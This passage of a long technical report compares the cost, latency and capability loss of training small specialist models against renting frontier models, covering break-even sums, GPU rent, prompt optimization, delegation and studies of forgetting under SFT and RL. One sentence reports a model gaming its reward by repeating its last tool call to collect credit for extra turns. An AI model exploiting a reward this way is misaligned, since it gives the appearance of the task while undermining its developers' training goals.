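$$N = \frac{F}{c_{\text{rented}} - c_{\text{own}}}$$

Here $F$ is the fixed cost, and the two $c$ terms are the costs per task of the rented model and the specialist.

ART·E's fixed cost is $5,080, made up of $80 for the training run and an assumed $5,000 for the engineer's week. A search cost 5.5 cents with o3 and about 0.08 cents with the trained model, a saving of 5.42 cents, so the project breaks even after about 94,000 searches. Against o4-mini, at 0.8 cents a search, the saving is 0.72 cents and the project breaks even after about 706,000 searches. A company with 1,000 searches a day would break even in three months against o3 and in almost two years against o4-mini.

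The break-even volume depends much more on the engineer's time than on the computing cost. If all 15 of OpenPipe's training jobs had cost $80 each, the break-even volume against o3 would rise from 94,000 to 114,000. If instead the engineer were new to RL and needed four weeks, it would rise to about 370,000.

Suppose the company also retrains twice in the first year, with two days' work and three runs each time, and spends $200 a month more on checking answers than it would with a rented model. This adds $6,880. With the 15 original runs included, the first year's fixed cost is $13,080, and the company breaks even at about 241,000 searches against o3 and 1.8 million against o4-mini.

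Only costs beyond those of a rented model belong in this sum. A rented model also needs a test set and some monitoring, and its prompt has to be retested when the provider retires the model version it was written for. A company that follows Corbitt's advice and tries prompting first will already have built the tools and most of the tests.

The formula also leaves out the cost of mistakes, which can easily exceed the computing bill. If a wrong answer costs $1 in somebody's time, ART·E's six-point lead over o3 is worth 6 cents a search, more than the 5.42 cents it saves on computing. Counting both lowers the break-even volume to about 44,000 searches. At the same $1 per mistake, a specialist six points worse than o3 would never recover its cost, even if it were free to run.

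### The same sum at late-2026 prices

*Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) lists October 2026 prices for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Input cached from an earlier call costs $0.10 per million. This discount matters for agents because the model rereads the whole conversation at every turn. For the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, the hosting company Chutes charges $0.039 per million input tokens, a tenth of that for cached input, and $1.25 per million output tokens.

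In a hypothetical five-turn mailbox search, the instructions and question are 1,000 tokens long, the mailbox returns 1,500 tokens after each of the first four turns, and the model writes 150 tokens per turn. The model reads 21,500 tokens over the whole search, but only 7,600 of them are new.

| | GPT-6.1-Sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| 7,600 new input tokens | 1.52 cents | 0.030 cents |
| 13,900 cached input tokens | 0.14 cents | 0.005 cents |
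| 750 output tokens | 0.75 cents | 0.094 cents |
| Whole search | 2.41 cents | 0.13 cents |

The example seems realistic. Gu and Lin measured a cost of 3.3 cents a question for GPT-6.1-Sol on HotpotQA, a public set of questions that require searching for several documents. The model made 5.4 calls on average and reasoned at length.

At a saving of 2.28 cents a search, it takes about 223,000 searches to recover the $5,080. That is more than twice as many as for o3, although GPT-6.1-Sol is a much newer model. Without caching, the same search on GPT-6.1-Sol would cost about 5 cents, and training would appear to pay off twice as fast.

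Chutes' price also probably underestimates the cost of serving a specialist model, because Chutes can serve many customers from one copy of a public model, while only one company would use a model trained to search its own mailboxes. Some of the saving therefore depends on how the company serves the model.

### A GPU that sits idle

If the company rents a GPU, the type of accelerator used here, it pays by the hour whether or not any requests arrive. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports mid-October prices of $2.74 an hour in actual transactions and a median of $3.53 in advertisements. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price to $4.50 on 1 October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. At these prices, a 24-hour training run costs between $66 and $108, which hardly changes the break-even volume. Serving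 can change it more, because the company may need the GPU all month.

Rent at $2.74 an hour comes to $2,000 a month. Searches on GPT-6.1-Sol cost 2.41 cents each, so the company needs about 83,000 searches a month just to cover the rent.

| Searches a month | Bill for GPT-6.1-Sol | Monthly saving after GPU rent | Time to recover $5,080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $1,205 | −$795 | never |
| 100,000 | $2,410 | $410 | about 12 months |
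| 300,000 | $7,230 | $5,230 | about 1 month |

At Nebius's price, the company with 100,000 searches would lose $875 a month.

A GPU that costs $2.74 an hour must handle about 3,400 searches an hour, or 2.5 million a month, to bring the cost down to 80 cents per thousand. A company that runs the GPU all month for 50,000 searches uses 2% of that capacity and pays 4 cents per search instead of 0.08 cents, which is more than GPT-6.1-Sol costs. A published cost per thousand requests is therefore of little use to a small company unless the report also gives the share of the time that the GPU was busy.

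Running the GPU only during office hours, about 220 hours a month, cuts the rent to about $600 and the break-even volume to 25,000 searches. However, a GPU may not be available in the morning. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes on-demand capacity as sold out across all types in early 2026, with customers refusing to give up machines they already had. A long contract guarantees the machine, but SemiAnalysis found that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour between October 2025 and March 2026. On-demand prices can rise faster. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports an increase from $2.69 to $3.28 in one month. A company should check that its plan still works if the rent rises by half.

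Several specialist models can share a GPU as LoRA adapters on one base model, and each extra adapter needs hardly any memory. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 gigabytes and a rank-1 adapter about 6 megabytes.

Suppose a company has five tasks with 50,000 requests a month each, all about as long as the mailbox search. No single task would save enough to cover the cost of its own GPU. Together, the five would cost $6,025 a month on GPT-6.1-Sol and $2,000 on one shared GPU, so the company would save $4,025 a month and recover the cost of five training projects in a little over six months. However, moving to a better base model would require retraining all five adapters, because an adapter fits only the weights it was trained with.

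A host can also spread the cost over several customers. OpenPipe advertises in its documentation 40% lower cost for a managed training service that runs the model's attempts on a shared cluster. This is the seller's figure and covers only training. For serving, a small company would want a host that loads its adapter onto a shared base model and charges by the token.

### Where the time goes

The time a user waits for an agent is roughly

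$$T = n\,(t_{\text{queue}} + t_{\text{read}} + t_{\text{write}} + t_{\text{tool}})$$

where $n$ is the number of turns. In each turn the request waits for a free server, the model reads the new input, it writes its output one token at a time, and the software waits for the tool. The model can read many tokens at once, so 1,500 tokens of input usually take much less time than 150 tokens of output.

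The next table applies this to the mailbox search, assuming that the large model reads 10,000 tokens a second and writes 60, and that the small one reads 30,000 and writes 150.

| Seconds | Large model | Small model | Small model, one turn fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue, per turn | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Reading, per turn | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Writing, per turn | 2.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tool, per turn | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
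| Turns | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 15.8 | 7.8 | 6.2 |

A smaller model shortens only the time spent reading and writing. If the mailbox took 2 seconds to respond instead of 0.2, five turns would take 24.8 seconds with the larger model and 16.8 with the smaller one, so the smaller model would save a third of the time instead of half. A reward for fewer turns reduces reading, writing, queueing and tool-call time, because it eliminates whole turns. Dropping one of five turns also cuts the cost of the search on GPT-6.1-Sol by 22%, from 2.41 to 1.87 cents.

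ART·E was smaller and was also trained to use fewer turns, so its lower latency doesn't show how much each change contributed. A before-and-after comparison from Prime Intellect, which sells training infrastructure, better isolates the effect of training. The finance company Ramp trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to find information in spreadsheets. On average, the model took 1.34 times as long as Claude Haiku 4.5 before training and 1.05 times as long afterwards. The model's size didn't change, so the reduction of about 22% probably came from shorter or fewer turns.

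The model's accuracy also rose from 56.25% to 66.25%, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61.88%. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 160 attempts, which would make the lead over Opus seven attempts. Before training, the model was a third slower than Haiku, even though it uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token.

RL can also make a model slower. If the reward covers only correctness and longer reasoning helps, training makes longer reasoning more likely. In the example, a small model that learned to write 600 tokens per turn instead of 150 would take 22.8 seconds, longer than the large model. GRPO as *DeepSeekMath* defined it adds to the problem by averaging the update over the tokens of each attempt. Each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 100-token one, so training discourages long wrong answers less.

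OpenPipe also lengthened its runs by mistake. According to ZenML, an early reward gave partial credit for extra turns to encourage exploration, and the model learned to repeat its last tool call until it reached the limit. A company should therefore record turns and output tokens during training, along with accuracy.

### Renting a cheaper model

All these break-even volumes depend on which rented model is used for comparison, and training looks best against the most expensive one. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) show how much this choice matters in *CRM-Agent-Bench*. They work at Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, and they tested 16 systems on 555 tasks in areas such as retail, travel and customer support. In each task, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. It succeeds only if it passes every check for that task, so an agent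 that issues a refund twice fails even if its reply is friendly.

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the cheaper models, had the highest success rate, 83.60%, and used the fewest tokens, about 24,000 a task. Running it on all 555 tasks cost $16.12, or 2.9 cents a task. Claude Opus 5 had the second-highest success rate and cost $191, or 34 cents a task. GPT-4.1 Nano cost only 0.4 cents a task but succeeded on 64.32% of tasks.

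These tasks use about as many tokens as the mailbox search. If a specialist could do them for 0.13 cents each, a $5,080 project would break even after about 15,000 tasks against Opus 5, but only after 183,000 against Gemini 3.8 Flash. A vendor could publish the first number and be right about the arithmetic, but a customer with any sense would have switched to the cheaper model before training anything. (Banerjee and colleagues charge every input token at the full rate, so their costs are not directly comparable with Gu and Lin's.)

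The lead in accuracy is less certain than the difference in price. Eight models scored within three points of each other in the main comparison, which ran each task once. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed first in two further rounds and averaged 85.53%, but it succeeded all three times on only 78.20% of the tasks. The 78.20% figure may matter more to a company that handles the same kind of request every day.

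Small open-weight models had the shortest response times. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B averaged 5.86 seconds of model time, and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling Small averaged 6.66. Nemotron tied for last place in accuracy, but Inkling Small reached 79.64%, four points behind the leader. Size alone doesn't explain the speed, since Muse Glimmer 30B, another open-weight model the team ran itself, was the slowest at 84.96 seconds. These times exclude waiting for tools. Nemotron made 7.68 tool calls per task, the most of any system, so it could no longer be the fastest in a company with a slow database.

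The overall ranking was a poor guide to performance on individual jobs. Muse Glimmer came twelfth overall but first in customer support, with 68.0% against 63.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Inkling Small was best at travel. These results required no training by the user, so a company may find a small open-weight model that already does its job well enough, though it can only find out by running several candidates on its own test.

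### Improving the prompt automatically

Software can now automate much of the search for a good prompt. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares one such method, also called GEPA, with GRPO. The method repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights.

GEPA starts by running the current prompt on a few training examples. The scorer returns a number for each attempt and a written explanation, such as which document the search missed. A language model reads the attempts and explanations, works out what went wrong, and writes a new prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same examples, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool. It then picks another prompt from the pool to improve. It can pick any prompt that gets the best score on at least one validation example, even if that prompt's average is mediocre. This keeps the search from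 using all its attempts on small variations of a single idea.

GEPA can use the text of an attempt and the reason it failed, so one failure may be enough to produce a useful instruction, such as "search for the wider region if the first document covers only a village". GRPO reduces each attempt to a reward and would need many failures to make the same behaviour more likely.

Qwen3 8B averaged 45.23 across six tasks with the original prompts, 48.91 after GRPO and 54.85 after GEPA. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task, and GEPA used about 3,900 on average. At the prices in the mailbox example, 3,900 attempts would cost about $5 on a small model and $95 on GPT-6.1-Sol, plus the cost of writing the new prompts. GRPO did better on one task, the AIME 2025 maths competition, scoring 38% against GEPA's 32%.

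The weak point of the comparison with GEPA is how little GRPO learned. On HotpotQA, GRPO improved the score from 42.33 to 43.33 after 24,000 attempts, while OpenPipe's run raised a model from 40% to 96% on a rather similar search task. Agrawal and colleagues got a similar result with full training and LoRA, so low rank was not the cause. Still, the comparison is better evidence of how quickly GEPA learns than of how much a well-tuned RL run could improve a model.

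Some of the same researchers were more cautious in a later paper, *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), which states that prompt optimization alone usually can't match the gains from changing the weights. They combined the two, using GEPA to revise the prompts after every six RL updates. On HoVer-hard, where the model checks a claim against several documents, the improved prompts alone gave 10.6%, the trained weights alone 11.6%, and both together 21.2%. On maths, almost all the improvement came from the weights. Ordinary RL levelled off below the combined method on all three of their main tasks, and on two of them the combined method reached RL's best score in a third of the training steps.

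This pattern makes sense because a prompt can give the model a document format or a company rule, but it can't easily make the model better at algebra. Many business tasks depend largely on such rules, and a better prompt may be enough for them.

Databricks' *Building State-of-the-Art Enterprise Agents 90x Cheaper with Automated Prompt Optimization* covers one such task, extracting structured records from long business documents. Databricks sells the service and helped develop GEPA, the prompt optimizer it used. Optimizing the prompt raised the score of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b by 4.3 points. That put it 2.2 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 with an unoptimized prompt, at about a ninetieth of the serving cost. When Databricks also optimized the prompt for Opus 4.1, Opus gained 6.4 points and retook the lead.

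That gain is about the size of ART·E's lead over o3. OpenPipe wrote o3's prompt carefully but by hand, so a prompt optimizer might have removed some of that lead. The tasks are different, and o3 had less room to improve at 90%, but testing it with an optimized prompt would have been cheap.

Databricks also compared GEPA with SFT on GPT-4.1. SFT gained 1.9 points, GEPA 2.1, and both together 4.8. GEPA was about 20% cheaper to serve than SFT, but Databricks based the SFT cost on OpenAI's higher prices for fine-tuned models. A company running its own open-weight model wouldn't pay that surcharge but would still pay for GEPA's longer prompts. The one-off cost of optimization made up a large share of Databricks' total at 1,000 requests and was negligible at 10 million.

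Prompts can reduce latency as well. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports a test on maths problems with a locally served DeepSeek model. GEPA's prompt instructed the model to give only the final answer after its reasoning. Average output fell from 1,104 tokens to 727, and average time fell from 65.9 seconds to 45.8. Accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8%, partly because the prompt also specified the answer format that the scorer required. The result comes from a single optimization run, and another run might have produced a worse prompt.

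With a very small budget, a prompt optimizer can fail to change the prompt. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), GEPA returned the original prompt unchanged in 15 of 21 runs (71%) with 250 model calls, and in 5% of runs with 1,000 calls.

Unlike an adapter, an optimized prompt can also be used with a different model. Agrawal and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 Mini with prompts that GEPA had optimized on Qwen3 8B. The average score rose by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the 12.2-point gain from optimizing on GPT-4.1 Mini directly. A company that expects to change models every few months can therefore keep most of the improvement it paid for.

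### Leaving the easy parts to a small model

A company can also keep the frontier model and give it less to do. In Gu and Lin's Delegent, which requires no training, the frontier model plans the work and writes the final answer, while a small model on the user's own GPU does the searching, reading and testing. The small model returns a short report, so the frontier model doesn't have to read every document.

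On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, GPT-6.1-Sol solved 29 of 50 tasks both alone and with help from Qwen3.8-27B. The help cut GPT-6.1-Sol's cost from $2.11 to $0.70 a task. If the user pays Chutes to run the small model instead of owning a GPU, the total is $0.81 a task, or 38% of the original cost. On 694 search questions, both setups answered 663 correctly, and delegation cut the frontier model's cost to 41% of what it was alone.

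Much of the saving came from a short instruction that tells the frontier model why its steps are expensive and asks it to delegate. With this instruction and no small model, the cost on DeepSWE fell to 60% of its original level. A small model with 2 billion parameters worked almost as well as the one with 27 billion, although neither could do the job alone. On 30 of the tasks, the larger one solved 5 by itself and the smaller one solved none.

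Delegation is less suitable for short tasks. When the frontier model needed fewer than 25 calls on its own, delegation typically cut the cost only to about 60% of the original, and in 11% of cases the cost went up. Delegation also lengthened the median DeepSWE task from 25 minutes to 38 and made short programming tasks take about twice as long, which would be a serious drawback for somebody waiting for an answer from their mailbox.

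Pairing the frontier model with a small model still weakens the financial case for training a specialist. On HotpotQA, the frontier model's cost fell from 3.3 cents per question to 0.8. The small model made about 29 calls per question, which would add roughly 0.75 cents at the rates in the mailbox example, for a total of about 1.6 cents. At that price, the break-even volume for a $5,080 specialist rises from 160,000 questions to around 360,000.

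### Copying a larger model's answers

If the company wants its own small model, SFT on a larger model's answers is usually simpler than RL. This means running the larger model on the company's inputs, throwing away the answers that fail a check, and training the small model on the rest. The company should first make sure that the provider's terms allow this.

TensorZero's *Distillation with Programmatic Data Curation* tested the method with successful answers from GPT-4o. On one task, navigating to a target in a text-based game, most of the small models did better than GPT-4.1 after training, at a fifth to a twentieth of the cost and two to four times the speed. This evidence is limited because TensorZero makes software for this kind of work and a game differs from a business process. But the savings are similar to those that companies report for RL, which suggests that much of the benefit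 comes from using a small model, whatever the training method.

For the mailbox assistant, 5,000 transcripts from GPT-6.1-Sol would cost about $120. The company could use OpenPipe's questions, reference answers and judge model to pick out the correct ones. A small model trained on these would also copy the larger model's habits, including unnecessary searches. The company could reduce this by collecting four transcripts per question, for about $480, and keeping only the shortest correct one.

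The filtered examples leave out the questions that the larger model always gets wrong, and RL might still find solutions to those by trial and error. Since RL needs the same questions and scorer, little of the work is wasted if the company tries SFT first and pays for RL only when the result falls short.

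## Controlled experiments on the loss of general capability

OpenPipe, Snorkel AI and most of the other companies tested their models only on the job they had trained them for. In academic experiments on forgetting, researchers train a base model on one task, then also test it on unrelated benchmarks and compare the scores with the base model's.

A model that stops training after ten updates will have lost almost none of its general capability, but only because it has learned almost nothing. To compare two training methods fairly, researchers train many models with each method, vary the settings, and measure how much general capability the models lose for the same gain on the new task.

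### Forgetting at equal gain

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues ran this comparison on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it on maths problems, chemistry questions or calls to software tools, using either SFT or GRPO on the same prompts. For SFT, larger models wrote the maths and chemistry answers, and the team kept only the correct ones. GRPO used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

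The team measured the old abilities with six benchmarks, including MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), IFEval (following instructions such as word limits) and HumanEval (programming). It trained dozens of models and, for each method, drew a curve through those with the best trade-offs between new and old abilities.

As performance on the new task improved, the old scores hardly changed along the RL curve but fell along the SFT curve. The fall was steepest in maths, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large drop in the old scores. In chemistry and tool use, the SFT models kept some of their old abilities at moderate accuracy on the new task, then lost them quickly as accuracy rose further. SFT on the chemistry questions showed the same trade-off in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

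These curves show the best results each method achieved over many runs. An RL run with badly chosen settings could make the model forget a great deal and would not appear on the curve, so a company's first run may do worse than the curve suggests.

### Distance from the base model

The team then looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best one was the KL divergence between the base model and the trained model on the new task's prompts:

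$$KL(\text{base} \,\|\, \text{trained}) = \sum_y p_{\text{base}}(y)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{base}}(y)}{p_{\text{trained}}(y)}$$

Suppose a question has four possible answers, and two of them, A and B, are correct. The base model is right 40% of the time. Two trained models are each right 96% of the time, but they divide that 96% differently between A and B.

| Answer | Base model | Keeps the old proportions | Copies B |
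|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| B (correct) | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| C (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| D (wrong) | 0.20 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| KL(base‖trained), in nats | 0 | 1.27 | 2.42 |

No longer giving the wrong answers adds 1.62 nats (the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural) for both trained models, and no model can become this accurate without an increase of that kind. The rest of the difference comes mostly from A, a right answer that the base model often gave and the copying model has almost stopped giving.

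SFT produces something like the copying model if whoever wrote the examples always chose B. RL doesn't push the model away from A in this way, because the model tries A three times as often as B and both earn the same reward.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove a version of this. If the base model answers many times and the wrong answers are discarded, 75% of the rest are A and 25% are B. No other fully correct model is closer to the base model than one that answers in those proportions. They also prove that RL converges to the closest correct model the network can represent, under conditions that real networks meet only approximately. In practice, RL may favour A more than the proof implies, because the model samples A more often. But even with A at 0.90 and B at 0.06, the divergence would be 1.35, far below 2.42.

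The proof measures distance as KL(trained‖base), the reverse of the direction that best predicted forgetting. In the example, the ranking is the same either way, with reversed figures of 0.73 and 2.00. The two directions can give different rankings in other cases, so the proof supports the prediction but doesn't establish it.

Testing the prediction took hundreds of runs, so the team used a network much smaller than a language model. They trained it to tell whether handwritten digits were odd or even and to recognise pictures of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and retested it on the clothing. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the network could solve the digit task in many ways, as in the example.

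Forgetting followed the same curve for SFT and RL when plotted against the KL divergence. The curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the best measure of how far the weights had moved accounted for 58%. The team also calculated the correct labels closest to what the network already tended to output and used them for SFT. This SFT run forgot less than RL, which is good evidence that forgetting depends on the final model rather than on whether SFT or RL produced it.

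The fit was looser in the language models, at $R^2 = 0.71$, which leaves more than a quarter of the variation unexplained. A company could still use the divergence as a warning sign, because it can be measured on the company's own prompts during training. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger shift on one task should damage performance on others.

### Training on the model's own attempts

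Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared SFT and GRPO on four models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, exam knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an equation reaching a target number. They then tested it on the other two tasks, on competition maths and on two sets of safety questions. A larger Llama model wrote the SFT answers. The results for the two larger models, in percentage points, were:

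| Model and new task | SFT: gain | SFT: average drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: average drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

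A negative drop is an improvement. SFT also damaged ordinary conversation. Llama 8B's answers to general requests were judged better than GPT-4's 41.6% of the time before training, 42.0% after GRPO on Countdown, and never after SFT on Countdown. The SFT model had presumably learned to answer everything with an equation. The published SFT answers for this puzzle contain only the result and no reasoning, so this is a harsh test of SFT.

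Chen and colleagues tested the differences between GRPO and SFT separately to see which one protected the old abilities. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except for the Llama models trained on instruction following. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older and simpler RL method that doesn't compare attempts within a group, learned much less than those trained with GRPO on most tasks but usually showed about as little forgetting. The remaining candidate was the source of the training text, which in RL is the model itself.

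Shenfeld and colleagues had reached the same conclusion with a different experiment. When they trained only on the model's own correct attempts, it forgot as little as it did under GRPO. When they trained on both right and wrong answers from outside the model, it forgot about as much as it did under SFT. Learning from mistakes is an advantage of RL, but it doesn't seem to be what protects other abilities.

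The attempts don't all have to come from the model's latest weights. Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, kept the correct ones and ran ordinary SFT on them. This matched the accuracy of SFT on the larger model's answers and caused mild or no forgetting. A company without RL software could do this with a scorer and an SFT service.

SFT on answers generated once by the base model caused severe forgetting. This is hard to reconcile with the theory in *RL's Razor*. Sampling answers from the base model and filtering them for correctness keeps A and B at 75% and 25%, so a model fitted to those answers should stay as close to the base as a fully correct model can. Chen and colleagues sampled only five answers per prompt, and the model may have memorised those instead of learning the proportions. The updates may also have been too large.

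The divergence also predicted forgetting less well here, with a correlation of 0.52 across all models, methods and tasks. The correlation is weak partly because it pools tasks with very different divergences, often in the hundreds for Countdown but below 50 for MMLU. But even within a single task, a smaller divergence sometimes came with a larger loss. After training on MMLU, Llama 1B lost 34.6 points with its own answers and 28.9 with the larger model's, although the divergence was smaller with its own. GRPO had both the smallest divergence and the smallest loss in every published comparison, so the measure still separates RL from SFT, but it is less reliable for choosing between two SFT runs.

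### Gentler supervised training

A later study casts doubt on how much of this comes from SFT itself. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) reran several of the published comparisons and changed only the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size, which is the number of examples used for each update.

They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to call software tools. One SFT run reached 67.35% on the new task, but its average on six old benchmarks fell from 64.97% to 54.26%. A second run, with a fifth of the learning rate and a quarter of the batch size, scored 1.03 points lower on the new task and 9.27 points higher on the old ones. The tool test has only 97 questions, so the difference on the new task was about one question. Anyone who compared the runs only on that task would have picked the first and missed its much larger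 loss on the old benchmarks.

The on-policy method in that comparison was self-distillation fine-tuning, not RL. The model makes its own attempts and learns from a copy of itself that is given the example answer. Joshi and colleagues also reran four of Chen and colleagues' experiments, this time with GRPO. In the table, the first number is the change on the new task and the second is the average change on five other tasks, both in points.

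| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.34 / −33.00 | +12.13 / +0.55 | +11.95 / −1.22 |
| Llama 8B, instructions | +22.56 / −25.92 | +18.16 / −1.60 | +21.39 / −1.97 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.32 / −24.00 | +6.23 / −2.72 | +8.65 / −0.09 |
| Llama 1B, instructions | +26.25 / −20.77 | +24.61 / −3.88 | +21.60 / −0.26 |

In the first row, gentler SFT matches GRPO on the task and loses no general capability. Its small lead over GRPO means little, because GRPO's gain varied by almost four points between repeated runs. In the third row, GRPO is clearly better on both task performance and general capability. The other two rows show a trade-off between these measures. Gentler SFT avoids most of the very large losses in the second column without any on-policy training.

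Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, using SFT on the model's own answers. It reduced forgetting, but the model never reached the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten passes through the data instead of two. Joshi and colleagues also used smaller batches, which give the model more updates in each pass. That may be why their models could still learn at a lower learning rate.

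Joshi and colleagues ran GRPO at a tenth of the original SFT run's learning rate for the 8B model and a twentieth for the 1B model, so some of GRPO's good results in the table may come from small updates. *RL's Razor* is better evidence on this point, because its RL and SFT runs covered overlapping ranges of learning rates and SFT still caused more forgetting.

But the two studies disagree about SFT. Joshi and colleagues found a training setting at which Qwen2.5-7B gained 34.6 points on questions from the same chemistry dataset and lost an average of only 1.4 points on benchmarks of its earlier abilities. The learning rate and batch size were within the range that Shenfeld and colleagues had searched. The two studies used somewhat different example answers and benchmarks, which might have affected the results. Joshi and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the amount of forgetting reported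 in a later paper from Shenfeld's group, and don't know why.

Two other papers report results consistent with those of Joshi and colleagues. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) studied distillation, where a model learns from a teacher model, and varied the source of the training text separately from the learning rate. The learning rate affected forgetting much more than the source did. At equal learning rates, training on the model's own text caused slightly more forgetting in nearly every comparison. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) added a sampling step that reshapes the examples before SFT. This often caused less forgetting than strong on-policy methods.

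So a company can preserve a model's other abilities without on-policy training, though on-policy training may make this easier. In the table, GRPO never lost more than two points, even though nobody had used the old benchmarks to choose its settings. SFT was safe only when its settings had been chosen that way. Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of learning rates than SFT. Its clearest advantage came on questions from the American bar exam, where the model had more to change. At its best balance, SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4.

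RL can also look safe because it has barely changed the model. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), a light RL run lowered other scores by only 0.2 points on average, but it raised the score on the new task by only 2.4 points. Chen and colleagues found in a simulation that RL also starts to cause forgetting when the new behaviour is far from anything the model already does. This could happen with a business task very unlike the base model's usual work, but nobody has measured it on a real one.

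### A fixed allowance for forgetting

Joshi and colleagues suggest a simple rule for choosing between training runs. The company decides in advance how many points the model may lose on old abilities, discards every version that loses more, and picks the best of the rest on the new task:

$$\max_\lambda\ \Delta_{\text{new}}(\lambda) \quad \text{subject to} \quad -\Delta_{\text{old}}(\lambda) \le \epsilon$$

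Here $\lambda$ stands for the training settings, the two $\Delta$ terms are changes from the base model, and $\epsilon$ is the largest loss allowed. In the tool-calling experiment, with a limit of two points, the company would reject the run that scored 67.35%, because it lost 10.7 points, and choose the run that scored 66.32% and lost 1.4 points.

The allowed loss of general capability can determine which method gains more on the task. On the bar exam, both methods could gain only 7 to 9 points with an allowance of two points. With an allowance of three, self-distillation gained 18.5 points and SFT still only 7.3. A company just short of a useful result should check how much it would gain by allowing one more point of loss before it gives up.

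The rule applies equally to RL. OpenPipe's training jobs for ART·E produced many versions to choose from. Running a few general benchmarks on the best five would have cost little compared with a week of an engineer's time.

A full set of old benchmarks may not be necessary. Joshi and colleagues used nine categories, but three of them alone (MMLU, competition maths and refusal of harmful requests) led to the same choice of settings on all three tasks. They also describe a search that starts with small batches, lowers the learning rate if the model has lost more than two points, and raises it otherwise. For SFT on the 7B model, this search needed four runs per task instead of 21. It found the best settings on two tasks and came within 2.7 points of the best combined score on the third, the bar exam.

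The test needs enough questions to distinguish a drop the size of the allowance from chance. Suppose that on 10% of questions, only one of the two models, the base or the specialist, answers correctly. With 300 questions, the standard error of the change in score is about 1.8 points, so a two-point drop could easily be chance. With 3,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.6 points. Joshi and colleagues used about 3,300 questions to choose settings and separate ones for the final results, except in the tool-calling task, where they used the same 97 questions for both.

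They also looked for a measure that would reveal forgetting without running the old benchmarks. The distance the weights had moved and the training loss on the new task didn't differ much between the runs that forgot badly and the runs that didn't. They don't report testing the KL divergence, which *RL's Razor* recommends, so it remains a candidate.

### What changes inside the model

Test scores can't show whether a model has lost an ability or merely stopped using it. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and searched for the attention heads its answers depended on. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in a text. The researchers tested individual heads by replacing their output with their output on an altered question.

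The search identified 297 of the base model's 576 heads. The model still used about 52% of those heads after SFT and about 68% after RL. The RL model also kept more of its earlier abilities. This suggests that RL adapts the model's existing mechanisms, while SFT replaces more of them.

The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the search selects about half of all heads in any version of the model. Picking the same number of heads at random would reproduce 46% of the base model's set for SFT and 51% for RL. The altered questions were also about chemistry, so the result describes how the model solves the new task and doesn't directly show what happened to the heads needed for programming or general knowledge.

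Rojas Nunez and colleagues started RL from the SFT model, not the base model, so their result applies to adding RL after SFT, as many companies do. It is rather encouraging, because the RL stage seems to have restored some of what SFT had displaced. They also report that the RL model forgot less despite a larger KL divergence, which they take as evidence against the explanation in *RL's Razor*. But they describe measuring the divergence on the old tasks, whereas the prediction in *RL's Razor* uses divergence on the new task. The study gives a reason to doubt that KL divergence fully explains forgetting, but it can't settle the matter with only one model and one task.

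### Replaying old material

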